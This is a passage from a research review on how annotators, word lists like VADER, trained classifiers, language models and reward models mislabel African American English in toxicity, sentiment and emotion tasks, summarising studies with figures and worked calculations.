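These correlations do not prove that the labels are wrong. Davidson's team began its search with terms from a hate speech database, which may have brought in an unusual selection of AAE tweets. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and they acknowledge that checking this would take a deep understanding of social norms. Almost all the correlations held when they removed the tweets containing each word in turn, so no single word was responsible for most of the pattern. The exception was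 the correlation for "hateful", which fell from 0.141 to 0.047 without the tweets that contained a reclaimed slur.

They then trained a classifier on each dataset and tested it on tweets held back from training. Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the classifier trained on Davidson's data labelled 46.3% of the AAE tweets and 9.0% of the white-aligned tweets "offensive". For "abusive" in Founta's data, the false positive rates were 26.0% for AAE tweets and 4.5% for white-aligned tweets. The classifiers also made the opposite error on white-aligned tweets. In Founta's data, 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had marked as spam, abusive or hateful were classified as "none", compared with 4.2% of the AAE ones.

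Accuracy alone would not have shown this problem. On Davidson's data, the classifier was correct on 94.3% of AAE tweets but only 87.5% of white-aligned ones. It had a false positive rate of 46.3% on AAE tweets not labelled offensive. Since it got only 5.7% of all AAE tweets wrong, that group made up at most about 12% of them (5.7/46.3). A high false positive rate in such a small group barely lowers accuracy.

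All of these rates treat the annotators' labels as correct, so they show that the classifiers also flagged AAE tweets that the annotators had not flagged. The same tendency appeared on new tweets. On the tweets collected by Blodgett and colleagues, the Davidson classifier gave AAE tweets an average probability of 38.7% of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. A second comparison, which did not depend on the dialect classifier, used tweets by people who had reported their own race in a survey. The figures were 20.0% for African American authors and 13.5% for white authors. Nobody had labelled the tweets in either comparison for toxicity, so the gaps are differences in output, not measured errors. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review, describes a separate study by Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber that found the same kind of bias in classifiers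 trained on five Twitter datasets.

### Telling annotators about dialect or race

Sap and colleagues also tested whether annotators would label AAE differently if they knew the dialect. They took 1,351 tweets from the two datasets and collected five judgements of each tweet from each of three separate groups of Mechanical Turk workers. The control group of 110 workers saw only the tweet. A second group of 143 also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third group of 81 saw the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. All the workers were asked whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

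| Question | Control | Told the likely dialect | Told the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could it offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the reductions are statistically significant except the drop from 26.9% to 23.2%. Annotators who knew the dialect answered "yes" to the first question about a fifth less often, and those who knew the race did so more than a quarter less often.

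The instructions make the result harder to interpret. Both groups also read that certain words, including a reclaimed slur and the suffix "-ass", are considered harmless in AAE or when Black people use them. Workers may have been applying that rule rather than thinking about dialect in general. About three-quarters of the workers were white, and Sap and colleagues note that some may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. The experiment shows that information about a tweet changes how workers label it, but not that the new labels were more accurate, because there were no reference labels from AAE speakers to compare them with.

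The percentages above also can't be used to estimate error in sentiment labels, because toxicity and sentiment are different. A tweet about a funeral can be very negative without being toxic, and a delighted tweet can be full of swearing. But the same misreading can cause errors in both kinds of label. An annotator who thinks "I saw his ass yesterday" is hostile could label it offensive in one task and negative or angry in another. Dorn and colleagues found a related pattern in emotion labels, which correlated more strongly with profanity-based AAE features when outsiders assigned them than when AAE speakers did.

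### Annotators' beliefs and identities

Annotators with the same information may still judge a text differently. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked people in the United States to rate posts and answer questions about their politics, identity and beliefs. In the first of two studies, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. In the second, 173 people rated 571 posts, 270 of them in AAE, and each post went to two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators.

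In the second study, conservative annotators and those with traditionalist values rated AAE posts as more offensive. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to do the same, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance. In the first study, none of these traits predicted how offensive people found the five AAE posts. Scores on the racist beliefs scale correlated only weakly (0.089) with rating those posts as racist. The correlation was far stronger for anti-Black posts, which people with higher scores tended to rate as less offensive (−0.513).

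Swearing may explain part of the difference between the two studies. The AAE posts in the first study contained no words the researchers classed as vulgar, while those in the second could include them. In the first study, conservative and traditionalist annotators found swearing in non-AAE posts more offensive than other annotators did.

Black and white annotators did not differ in how offensive they found AAE posts, which the researchers had not expected. The researchers recorded annotators' race but not their knowledge of AAE, so the result is weak evidence of how AAE speakers would label the posts. It does suggest that recruiting annotators by race alone may not change the labels much.

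### Reported errors in GoEmotions

Evidence on wrong emotion labels is less controlled. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, checked 1,000 random comments from GoEmotions and judged 308 to be mislabelled (The Next Web, 2022). For example, raters had marked "daaaaaamn girl!" as anger and "hell yeah my brother" as annoyance. All 82 raters were native English speakers from India, and they saw each comment without its author or the forum it came from. Surge AI blames many of the errors on this missing context and on the raters' unfamiliarity with American slang and culture.

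That explanation is plausible, but Surge AI did not test it by giving the same task to American raters. The company also sells a competing service, and its checkers judged whether an existing label was reasonable instead of labelling the comments afresh. Many of its examples don't involve dialect. Raters labelled "These 2 are repulsive little kids" as approval, for example, though the sentence should be clear to anyone who reads standard English. The 308 errors therefore aren't a count of missed American idioms, and they give no error rate for AAE.

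Demszky and colleagues defended their choice of raters for GoEmotions by citing research in which Indian and American English speakers judged emotions along largely the same dimensions. But that research concerned tone of voice, so it is weak evidence that the two groups understand the same written idioms. *iSarcasm* (2019) cites a more relevant comparison, in which Indian and American annotators disagreed about sarcasm more often than annotators of the same nationality did. Some of the errors in GoEmotions probably come from missed idioms, but nobody has measured how many.

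Ordinary sentiment datasets contain wrong labels too. *Sentiment analysis is not solved! Assessing and probing sentiment classification* (2019) examined sentences that sentiment classifiers had got wrong and found that 277 had been mislabeled in the original data. Idioms were another common source of error, with 132 cases. The study did not look at dialect.

### Community members and outside annotators

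*Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019) compares how insiders and outsiders labelled tweets by young Black people in Chicago. The dataset contains 1,851 tweets with images from 173 users in the online network of a teenage gang member. Two African American Chicagoans with local knowledge labelled the tweets, as did two social work students, one African American and one white. The students had trained for the task and spent a week observing accounts from the dataset. The table gives the share of tweets to which each person applied a label, and the correlation between the two pairs' combined labels.

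| Label | Students | Community members | Correlation between the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 2.9% and 4.8% | 13.4% and 20.3% | 0.38 |
| Loss | 15.9% and 15.3% | 18.6% and 11.8% | 0.84 |
| Substance use | 11.7% and 17.2% | 12.6% and 12.3% | 0.78 |

The outsiders saw less aggression than the community members, though the toxicity studies might lead one to expect the opposite. Patton and colleagues suggest that community members were cautious because missing a real threat could lead to the death of someone they knew, while the outsiders, who were students, may have been trying not to reinforce a stereotype. The pairs agreed closely on loss, which covers grief and is the closest of the three labels to an emotion. Trained outsiders can therefore label some kinds of feeling much as community members do.

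With only four annotators, individual habits could account for much of the disagreement. Much of it also came from the images. Community members recognised faces, places and hand gestures that the students did not, and they knew which gestures showed disrespect to a rival gang. Patton and colleagues argue that hiring more outsiders would probably not have revealed what the gestures meant. The students also sometimes misunderstood "asl", a spelling of "as hell", though it appeared in only seven tweets.

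Outsiders would have seen too much aggression in a tweet described in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (Frey, Patton and colleagues, 2018), an earlier article from the same project. The tweet includes the words "aint kill yo mans" and seems to refer to a real death, but two formerly gang-involved young men who advised the researchers recognised it as a lyric by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. Since missing knowledge can lead outsiders to overlook aggression in one tweet and imagine it in another, adjusting all their labels in the same way would not fix the problem.

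### How a test can miss the error

Suppose annotators label 1,000 neutral posts in SAE and 1,000 in AAE, and wrongly mark 5% of the SAE posts and 20% of the AAE posts as negative. The training and test labels both contain these mistakes, and a model learns to reproduce the labels exactly.

| | SAE | AAE |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that are really neutral | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Posts that annotators and model call negative | 50 | 200 |
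| Posts that annotators and model call neutral | 950 | 800 |
| True false positive rate | 50/1,000 = 5% | 200/1,000 = 20% |
| False positive rate according to the test | 0/950 = 0% | 0/800 = 0% |

The test shows no errors in either variety because the model's answers always match the labels. Anyone who used the model to study opinion would conclude that AAE speakers were four times as likely to be negative, even though every post was neutral.

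A model that correctly labelled every post neutral would score lower, so a developer choosing between the two models by test score would pick the biased one. The correct model's answers on the 50 mislabelled SAE posts and 200 mislabelled AAE posts would count as mistakes, giving it an accuracy of 95% on SAE and 80% on AAE.

A model can learn a mistake that annotators make whenever they see a particular word, whereas random mistakes partly cancel out over many training examples. Zhou and colleagues give three examples of wrong labels in the test portion of Founta's dataset, none involving African American English (AAE). One of their models, trained on the third of the data that was easiest to learn, agreed with the wrong label in all three cases, so its wrong answers were scored as correct. Detecting such errors requires relabelling the test texts without repeating the original annotators'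 mistakes, for example by recruiting annotators who speak the dialect.

### Whether there is a correct label

Some researchers doubt the assumption in the example above that each post has one correct label. Frey and colleagues found that their two advisers sometimes interpreted the same tweet differently, and suggest that a post may not have one right meaning. On this view, labels from AAE speakers are one more set of readings and are no more correct than anyone else's.

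People who share a dialect can disagree about labels, sometimes widely. For *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), three native speakers of each of several Arabic dialects judged whether comments in their own dialect were sexist. In one dialect, the share of comments labeled sexist ranged from 33.2% to 55.3% across the three annotators, even though they all read the same comments and passed the quality checks. Unfamiliarity with the dialect can't explain that range. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) compared annotators from different countries and found that they disagreed mainly because of sarcasm and personal bias on divisive topics.

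Authors often know what they meant, so researchers can ask them. *iSarcasm* does this and labels texts by whether their authors intended sarcasm. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (2026) uses a dataset of 1,001 event descriptions, each written to express a given emotion. After the dataset's makers removed the emotion word, five readers tried to name the emotion. They got it wrong 27.8% of the time for male authors and 23.6% of the time for female authors. Majority voting lowered the error rates to 23.4% and 18.2% but widened the gap from 4.2 to 5.2 percentage points. The study compared men and women, not dialects, but researchers could use the same design with AAE writers.

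The strength of this reply depends on what the annotators have to judge. The GoEmotions raters had to identify the emotion the writer expressed, and a writer can often say whether they got it right. Grammar can also settle some cases. A reader who thinks "She BEEN married" means her marriage has ended has misunderstood AAE, no matter how many other annotators agree. Offensiveness is harder to settle this way, because an author may mean no harm and still offend a reader who understands every word.

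## How word lists and trained models turn dialect features into errors

The simplest sentiment programs look up each word in a list of scores. Others learn from labelled texts which words to count as evidence for a label, and many newer ones build on large language models. Dialect can cause errors in all of them, but the errors are easiest to trace in word lists, because anyone can redo the arithmetic by hand.

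### Word lists

VADER is a free program that scores the sentiment of social media posts. To build its word list, Hutto and Gilbert (2014) collected more than 9,000 words, emoticons and slang terms and paid Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to rate them from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). Ten workers rated each entry without a surrounding sentence. Hutto and Gilbert kept the entries, about 7,500, whose average rating was not zero and whose ratings had a standard deviation below 2.5. "Good" scored 1.9 and "horrible" scored −2.5.

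The program's rules are public too. Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, give the version that comes with NLTK, a toolkit for the programming language Python. For each scored word, the program checks the three words before it. An intensifier such as "very" directly before the word moves its score 0.293 further from zero. A negator such as "not", "never" or "ain't" multiplies the score by −0.74. The program then adds up the adjusted scores to get a sum s, and converts it to a final score between −1 and 1:

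final score = s / √(s² + 15)

"He ain't never happy" uses negative concord and means the same as "He is never happy". The table shows the calculation for both sentences, using a score of 2.7 for "happy".

| Step | He is never happy. | He ain't never happy. |
|---|---|---|
| Score for "happy" | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Apply "never" | 2.7 × −0.74 = −1.998 | 2.7 × −0.74 = −1.998 |
| Apply "ain't" | no change | −1.998 × −0.74 = 1.479 |
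| Final score | −0.46 | +0.36 |

VADER has no rule for negative concord, the use of two or more negative words to express a single negation. It applies each negator in turn, so the two cancel out and a sentence describing an unhappy man gets a positive score.

The sign would be wrong whatever positive score "happy" had, because two negators multiply any score by 0.74², or about 0.55, which leaves a positive word positive. "It is never good" gets −0.34 and "It ain't never good" gets +0.26. Negative words get the opposite error. Kelber, in *Sentiment Analysis*, prints the beginning of VADER's word list, where "bad" has a score of −2.5. "It is never bad" therefore gets +0.43, and "It ain't never bad" gets −0.33.

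VADER scores some cases of negative concord correctly. Its list of negators omits "nobody", so it counts only one negator in "Ain't nobody happy" and correctly gives the sentence −0.46. For the same reason, it counts none in the SAE sentence "Nobody is happy" and wrongly gives it +0.57. Some other features of AAE grammar don't affect the score. "He happy" and "He is happy" both get +0.57, because VADER gives "is" no score. These examples show how errors arise, but measuring their frequency requires a set of labelled AAE texts.

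Vocabulary causes errors as well. In VADER's word list, "ass" has the same score as "bad", −2.5, so VADER counts the word as negative even when AAE speakers use it for emphasis, as in "a long ass day", or say "his ass" to mean "him".

| Sentence | Sum of word scores | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| That was a very good movie. | 1.9 + 0.293 = 2.193 | +0.49 |
| That was a good ass movie. | 1.9 − 2.5 = −0.6 | −0.15 |
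| I saw him yesterday. | 0 | 0 |
| I saw his ass yesterday. | −2.5 | −0.54 |

VADER makes some allowance for slang. Its code gives seven special phrases their own scores, including "bad ass" (1.5) and "the bomb" (3). These exceptions help only with the listed phrases, though, and AAE speakers can put "ass" after many adjectives.

Hutto and Gilbert's method of collecting scores makes this kind of error likely. Suppose eight of ten raters know a word only as an insult and give it −3, while the other two know a harmless use and give it 0. The average is −2.4 and the standard deviation is 1.2, so the word easily passes the filter. The two raters who know the harmless use only move the score from −3 to −2.4, much as a majority vote can override the one annotator who understood a text.

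A word missing from a list counts as zero, so a text that expresses its feeling mainly through unlisted words is scored as neutral. Hutto and Gilbert point out that LIWC, an older word list popular with psychologists, leaves out slang, acronyms and emoticons. VADER covers many more of these. It classified tweets as positive, negative or neutral with an F-score of 0.96, compared with 0.84 for individual human raters. However, an average across all tweets can hide a high error rate on a language variety that makes up a small share of them.

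### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier has no ready-made list of scores. It works out from labelled examples how strongly each word points to each label. Naive Bayes, one of the simplest methods, does this by counting. For each word in a new text, it updates the odds that the text is negative:

new odds = old odds × (share of negative texts with the word / share of other texts with the word)

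Suppose a training set has 1,000 tweets labelled negative and 1,000 labelled otherwise, and "finna", which means "about to", occurs in 30 of the negative tweets and 10 of the others. The word is three times as common in the negative tweets, so its presence in a new tweet raises the odds that the tweet is negative from even to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. "Finna" expresses no feeling and counts as evidence only because it appeared more often in tweets labelled negative.

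Such an imbalance can come from annotators who mistook AAE for hostility, or from an unusual sample of AAE tweets. It can also arise when "finna" often appears in the same tweet as a swear word that annotators marked as negative.

The choice of method matters when the swear word is the real reason for the labels. Naive Bayes treats every word as independent evidence, so if the swear word also has a ratio of 3, a tweet with both words reaches odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% probability, even though "finna" adds no information. Logistic regression, the method behind the quality filter described earlier, fits all its weights together and can leave the weight for "finna" close to zero. But if annotators chose the negative label because of the dialect, "finna" does predict the label, and a better method will learn the bias too.

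Chance can also skew the ratios of rare forms. If "finna" occurs in only three training tweets and two happen to be negative, its ratio is 2. The classifier has no evidence about a form that never occurs in the training data.

Neural models such as BERT also use word order and context, which lets them pick up on a construction such as habitual "be" without anyone having listed it as a feature. This makes it hard to tell what a particular prediction is based on, so researchers change the text and check whether the prediction changes.

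Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tested how word choice and grammar each affect hate speech classifiers. They trained one BERT classifier on Davidson's tweets and another on Founta's, and ran both on 50,000 tweets that the dialect classifier had rated at least 90% likely to be AAE. To test word choice, they replaced the swear words in about 6,000 of these tweets with milder words of similar meaning. To test grammar, they searched the 50,000 tweets for phrases typical of four groups of AAE constructions. The table shows how often the classifiers applied three of their labels.

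| AAE tweets | Offensive (Davidson) | Abusive (Founta) | Hateful (Founta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 28.5% | 19.9% | 5.4% |
| With swear words, original wording | 96.2% | 67.8% | 27.9% |
| The same tweets, swear words replaced | 64.1% | 51.0% | 5.5% |
| With auxiliaries such as "finna" or "we was" (4,169) | 28.3% | 20.7% | 5.6% |
| With phrases such as "he be" or "I been" (1,211) | 27.9% | 21.5% | 5.3% |
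| With markers such as "ain't" or "steady" (1,893) | 28.7% | 21.7% | 5.5% |
| With phrases such as "don't never" or "he don't" (138) | 25.4% | 20.3% | 2.2% |

Replacing the swear words lowered the share of tweets labelled offensive by a third and the share labelled hateful by four fifths. The classifier trained on Davidson's data labelled a tweet with the words "a complete stranger that knew about her ass" offensive, but not when "butt" replaced "ass". Tweets with the grammatical phrases got much the same labels as the full set, and for the three larger groups, every figure is within two percentage points of the full set's. Harris and colleagues conclude that swear words have a large effect on the labels and that these four kinds of grammar have little.

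The evidence on swear words is strong because it compares two versions of the same tweet, but the evidence on grammar is much weaker. Harris and colleagues compared AAE tweets that contained certain phrases with AAE tweets in general, and had no SAE versions of the same sentences. Their comparison therefore can't show whether AAE grammar raised the rate across the whole collection. The dialect classifier had also selected the tweets by vocabulary, and even the largest grammar group made up only 8% of them. In the smallest group, which includes negative concord, the 2.2% in the "hateful" column represents only three tweets.

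Swear words also don't explain all the offensive labels. After the replacements, the classifier trained on Davidson's data still labelled 64.1% of the tweets offensive, more than twice the rate for the full set. Imperfect replacement may be part of the reason. When Harris and colleagues checked 50 reworded tweets by hand, only 78% had lost all their swear words and kept their meaning. The tweets' topics and dialect spellings may also matter. A few tweets got a harsher label after the change. For example, the Founta classifier switched 133 from normal to abusive.

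Nobody had labelled these AAE tweets for hate speech either, so the study could measure changes in output but not errors. A sentiment classifier could give swear words a similar weight if its training labels tied them to negative feeling, but Harris and colleagues did not test sentiment classifiers.

### Language models

A language model converts the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a text into long lists of numbers called hidden states, which it uses to predict the next token. It learns to do this in pretraining. Developers then refine the model in post-training, often with a reward model, a separate program that scores the quality of answers.

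*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) compared matched SAE and AAE texts at each of these stages to find where AAE puts language models at a disadvantage. In a separate embedding test, the matched texts were very similar in meaning. The main tasks were reasoning problems, so the results provide only indirect evidence about sentiment.

Yang first confirmed the disadvantage by testing eight models on about 1,200 problems in mathematics, programming, logic and planning, each posed in both SAE and AAE. Every model scored lower on the AAE versions, both with and without step-by-step reasoning, by between 1.5 and 5.7 percentage points. With step-by-step reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the SAE problems and 88.0% of the AAE ones.

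#### Tokens per word

A tokenizer splits text into tokens using a vocabulary of strings that are frequent in a training corpus. A common SAE spelling therefore often gets its own token, while an AAE spelling is split into several. In Yang's example, "building" can be one token and "buildin'" three. AAE tweets averaged 0.07 more tokens per word than SAE rewrites of the same tweets, or about seven more per 100 words.

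Yang also counted tokens in SAE texts that a rule-based program had converted into five other varieties. The AAE, Appalachian and Chicano English versions typically had more tokens than the originals, and the Indian and Singaporean versions had fewer. The varieties ranked in the same order for all seven tokenizers, which use three methods and span seven years of development, so a fault in one tokenizer or method cannot explain the pattern. The counts do not show that extra tokens cause wrong answers. The total also depends on how many words a conversion adds or removes, so a low count is not evidence that a model handles a variety well.

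#### Character-level tokens

Yang tested whether tokenization causes the accuracy gap by giving nine models the problems one character at a time, so that words in Standard American English and African American English were split the same way. The gap should have shrunk if the usual tokenization caused it. It widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no statistically significant change overall.

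The models' uncertainty about the next token was also higher for the AAE version in 93.0% of the pairs, with either kind of token. The paper's introduction describes this gap as narrower with character tokens, but the results show no systematic narrowing.

The test therefore rules out splitting words at inference as the main cause of the gap, but the tokenizer may still contribute. All nine models were pretrained on ordinary tokens, and they may have learned less about AAE words because the tokenizer split those words into pieces during pretraining. Checking this would require training a model on characters from the start.

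Yang also trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's hidden state whether a problem was in SAE or AAE. It was right at least 99.0% of the time with ordinary tokens and at least 86.4% with characters. Developers often build sentiment classifiers by adding a similar small classifier on top of a language model's hidden states. If AAE text is labeled negative more often in the training data, the added classifier could treat the dialect itself as evidence of negative sentiment. This is an inference from how such classifiers work, and Yang did not test it.

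#### Gradients for matched pairs

A gradient is the set of adjustments that further training on a text would make to a model so that it predicts that text better. If a model treated dialect as only a difference in form, an SAE problem and its AAE version should produce similar gradients.

Yang computed the gradients for nine base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained, and measured how closely each pair of gradients pointed in the same direction. A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. For comparison, Yang did the same with unrelated SAE problems and with SAE problems with random character changes.

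| Compared with the SAE version | Average similarity of gradients |
|---|---|
| An unrelated SAE problem | 0.57 |
| The same problem, 5% of characters replaced | 0.50 |
| The same problem, random characters inserted (5% rate) | 0.47 |
| The same problem, 15% of characters deleted | 0.36 |
| The same problem in AAE | 0.35 |
| The same problem, random capitals | 0.34 |
| The same problem, alternating capitals | 0.29 |

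The AAE and SAE versions of a problem produced less similar gradients than two completely different SAE problems did, so what a model learns from a text depends on its dialect. Difficult problems are unlikely to explain the mismatch, since the similarity of a pair's gradients had almost no correlation with whether the models solved both versions (−0.013).

Yang takes the result to mean that AAE is harder for models to learn from, which is more than the measurement shows. The table shows that gradients depend strongly on how a text looks. Alternating capitals disrupted the gradient more than AAE did, even though they leave every word intact. The unrelated SAE problems came from the same benchmark and may have shared its style and layout, which would raise their similarity.

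Prediction error is a simpler measure and gives clearer evidence of a gap. It was higher on the AAE versions for all nine models, by an average of 0.56 nats per token. Nats are logarithmic units, and this difference means that the probability a model gives to the actual next token is typically about 43% lower in AAE (1 − e^−0.56). This is consistent with the small share of AAE in pretraining corpora, but Yang did not test whether training on more AAE would close the gap.

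#### Reward models

If reward models gave lower scores to conversations containing AAE, post-training could teach a language model to treat AAE as a sign of a bad answer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire et al., 2025) had already reported biases against AAE in reward models. Yang tested ten reward models by giving each the same problem in SAE and in AAE, followed by the same correct answer. Only the dialect of the problem differed, so a reward model that ignored dialect would give both versions the same score.

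Eight of the ten showed a statistically significant average difference. Five of these gave higher scores with SAE and three with AAE. On average, scores were higher with SAE in programming problems and with AAE in logic and planning problems, and did not differ significantly in mathematics. All of these effects were small. The result rules out a uniform penalty on AAE, at least for reasoning problems with correct answers.

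In another test, Yang had reward models score single-token replies to a prompt asking for "the greatest thing ever". Tokens that occurred only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than tokens that occurred only in SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This counts against the explanation that reward models simply give dialect words lower scores. But it is poor evidence that they score AAE higher because it is AAE, since the words also differ in meaning. For example, "regardless" would be an odd answer to the prompt in any variety.

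#### Dialect compared with noise

Yang also checked whether models treat AAE like text full of typing errors. AAE resembled text with random character changes on the measures of prediction and gradients. But AAE lowered answer accuracy by 3.09 percentage points on average, while the random changes and translations into other languages lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.23. Unfamiliar spelling alone is therefore unlikely to explain the lower accuracy, so correcting the spelling of AAE before a model processes it may not be enough.

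Yang concludes that the disadvantage builds up at every step of the process. The tests find differences between SAE and AAE at every step, but Yang trained no models and acknowledges that the experiments cannot show when in training the disparities arise. They also do not show how much each difference contributes to a wrong answer, or whether the same differences would cause errors in sentiment labels.

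### Traits that models associate with AAE speakers

Language models also associate AAE with unfavourable traits. Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models statements with the same meaning in SAE and AAE and measured the probability the models assigned to various adjectives describing the speaker. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) summarises the results: most of the models linked AAE to adjectives more negative than any human stereotypes about African Americans recorded since the 1930s, yet gave more favourable ones when the prompt named the speaker's race. Abdullah and Orji also tested ten models on judgements of possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, and found more negative associations for AAE and Nigerian Pidgin than for SAE in all ten. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues,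 2026) reports how models rated matched tweets for traits such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. The gap between SAE and AAE grew when a model rated both versions side by side, and grew further when the prompt named the dialects. Kondapally and colleagues describe this last result as contrary to the earlier work, though naming a dialect is not the same as naming a race. These results are not themselves sentiment errors, because a sentiment label describes the feeling in a text, not the character of its author. A model could associate a tweet with low intelligence and still correctly label it as joyful. Ratings of a tweet's aggression come closer to a label for anger, but a difference between two matched tweets shows only that the model is inconsistent, not which rating is wrong.

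## Sentiment and emotion errors on African American English

The strongest evidence that emotion classifiers mislabel AAE comes from Dorn and colleagues, who checked the classifiers' output against labels from AAE speakers. Most other studies lack such labels and instead compare a classifier's output on AAE and SAE texts, which shows differences but not which outputs are wrong.

### Tweets from Los Angeles

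Dorn and colleagues started with 5.8 million geotagged tweets posted in Los Angeles County between September 2010 and November 2014. They dropped tweets with links and tweets of five tokens or fewer, which left 2.7 million.

They did not sort these tweets into AAE and other English. Instead, they gave each tweet a dialect density, a score for how many AAE features it contains. Fifteen detectors each look for one feature, such as habitual "be", completive "done", a dropped copula, or "steady" for something that happens continuously ("She steady complaining about him"). Three of the detectors look for the n-word, for "ass" as an intensifier or pronoun, and for slang such as "finna". The researchers rescaled each detector's output to run from 0 to 1 and took the average:

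dialect density = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f₁₅) / 15

The researchers counted a tweet as AAE-dense if it scored 0.07 or more. One feature at full strength adds 1/15, or 0.067, so a tweet needs slightly more than one full-strength feature to qualify. Fewer than 15% of the 2.7 million tweets reached the cut-off. As a check, they compared the scores with census data for the places where people tweeted. Density rose with the African American share of the population (a correlation of 0.68) and fell with the white share (−0.66).

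The researchers drew 875 tweets for the labelled test set, about half of them AAE-dense. Twelve annotators shared the work and rated seven emotions in each tweet as absent, slightly present or strongly present. Three were African Americans who speak AAE (the in-group annotators), and nine did not speak AAE. As reference labels, the researchers used only the in-group annotators' ratings for the AAE-dense tweets and the whole panel's ratings for the others.

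In-group annotators marked more emotion than outsiders did in both AAE-dense tweets and other tweets, except that outsiders marked more disgust in the AAE-dense ones. The groups differed significantly on sadness, anger, fear and disgust, but not on joy. In-group annotators agreed with each other most about anger, with a kappa of 0.71, compared with 0.50 among outsiders.

### False anger and missed joy

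Three of the seven systems did too poorly for their errors to reveal much about dialect: the NRC word list and small versions of the language models Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, with average F-scores between 0.15 and 0.20. The other four scored between 0.45 and 0.59. They were SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier based on BERT; RobertaGo, a similar model trained on GoEmotions; GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024; and Latimer, a version of GPT-4o-mini trained further on texts such as oral histories.

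SpanEmo found anger in 60% of the AAE-dense tweets in which AAE speakers had found none. On tweets that were not AAE-dense, its false positive rate for anger was 25%. The table gives the largest gaps. The third column is the error rate over the whole sample, and the last is the rate on AAE-dense tweets divided by the rate on the others.

| Error | Model | Overall rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| False anger | GPT-4o-mini | 12% | 2.8 |
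| False anger | Latimer | 11% | 2.6 |
| False anger | RobertaGo | 15% | 2.3 |
| False anger | SpanEmo | 37% | 2.3 |
| False disgust | GPT-4o-mini | 15% | 2.9 |
| False disgust | RobertaGo | 2% | 2.5 |
| False disgust | Latimer | 16% | 2.3 |
| Missed joy | GPT-4o-mini | 9% | 4.0 |
| Missed joy | Latimer | 8% | 3.5 |
| Missed joy | SpanEmo | 11% | 1.8 |
| Missed sadness | SpanEmo | 32% | 3.1 |

A model can have a high ratio but a low error rate. GPT-4o-mini has a higher ratio for anger than SpanEmo, but its overall rate of 12% implies that it falsely detected anger in roughly 7% of ordinary tweets and 21% of AAE-dense ones. SpanEmo's 35-percentage-point gap would affect far more people.

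The fourfold ratio for joy rests on few tweets. The models' published error rates imply that about 260 of the 875 tweets expressed joy, and GPT-4o-mini missed 9% of those, or about two dozen. The ratio could change considerably if a handful of tweets were labeled differently. The evidence on anger is firmer, because GPT-4o-mini made about three times as many errors on anger and SpanEmo about ten times as many.

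GPT-4o-mini falsely reported joy 1.6 times as often on ordinary tweets as on AAE-dense ones, and Latimer and SpanEmo showed similar gaps. The models were therefore less likely to report joy in AAE, whether or not it was present, and more likely to report anger. All four models also falsely reported disgust more often on AAE-dense tweets. The results for sadness varied more across models. SpanEmo missed it 3.1 times as often on AAE-dense tweets as on ordinary ones, while the other three missed it only 1.3 to 1.5 times as often.

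All of this does not show up in average scores. Averaged over the emotions, GPT-4o-mini's precision was 0.55 on the whole sample and 0.57 on AAE-dense tweets, and its recall was 0.70 and 0.69, respectively. A developer who looked only at these averages would conclude that the model handled AAE as well as other English.

### Swearing and grammar

Dorn and colleagues fitted a linear regression for each emotion and each annotator or model to estimate how much a label changes when a given AAE feature is present. The figures below are the average size of the statistically significant effects across emotions.

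| Feature | In-group annotators | Outsiders | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ass" as intensifier or pronoun | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| The n-word | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

Both features affected the labels of outsiders and models more than those of AAE speakers. Completive "done", a purely grammatical feature, had the most influence on the AAE speakers' labels (0.29). This fits the idea that outsiders and models react to words that look like insults, whereas people who know the variety also take meaning from its grammar. There were only three AAE speakers, though, so the figure for "done" could reflect one person's habits.

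In the same regressions, the AAE features together explained 27% of the variation in SpanEmo's anger labels, 26% in outsiders' labels, 20% in AAE speakers' labels and 17% in GPT-4o-mini's. Reliance on these features may therefore account for many of SpanEmo's false anger labels, but it explains GPT-4o-mini's less well.

Swear words count towards the dialect score, so the AAE-dense half of the sample contains more swearing than AAE in general. The error rates may therefore be higher than they would be for text with AAE grammar but no swearing, such as a polite product review.

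Newer evidence suggests that anger ratings rise for AAE even without added swearing. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, wrote 20 short messages in SAE and made an AAE version of each by applying nine features, none of which involves swearing. They include habitual "be", negative concord and "-in'" for "-ing". Nineteen language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each message was angry. All 19 labeled the AAE versions angry more often, by 15 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant for nine models.

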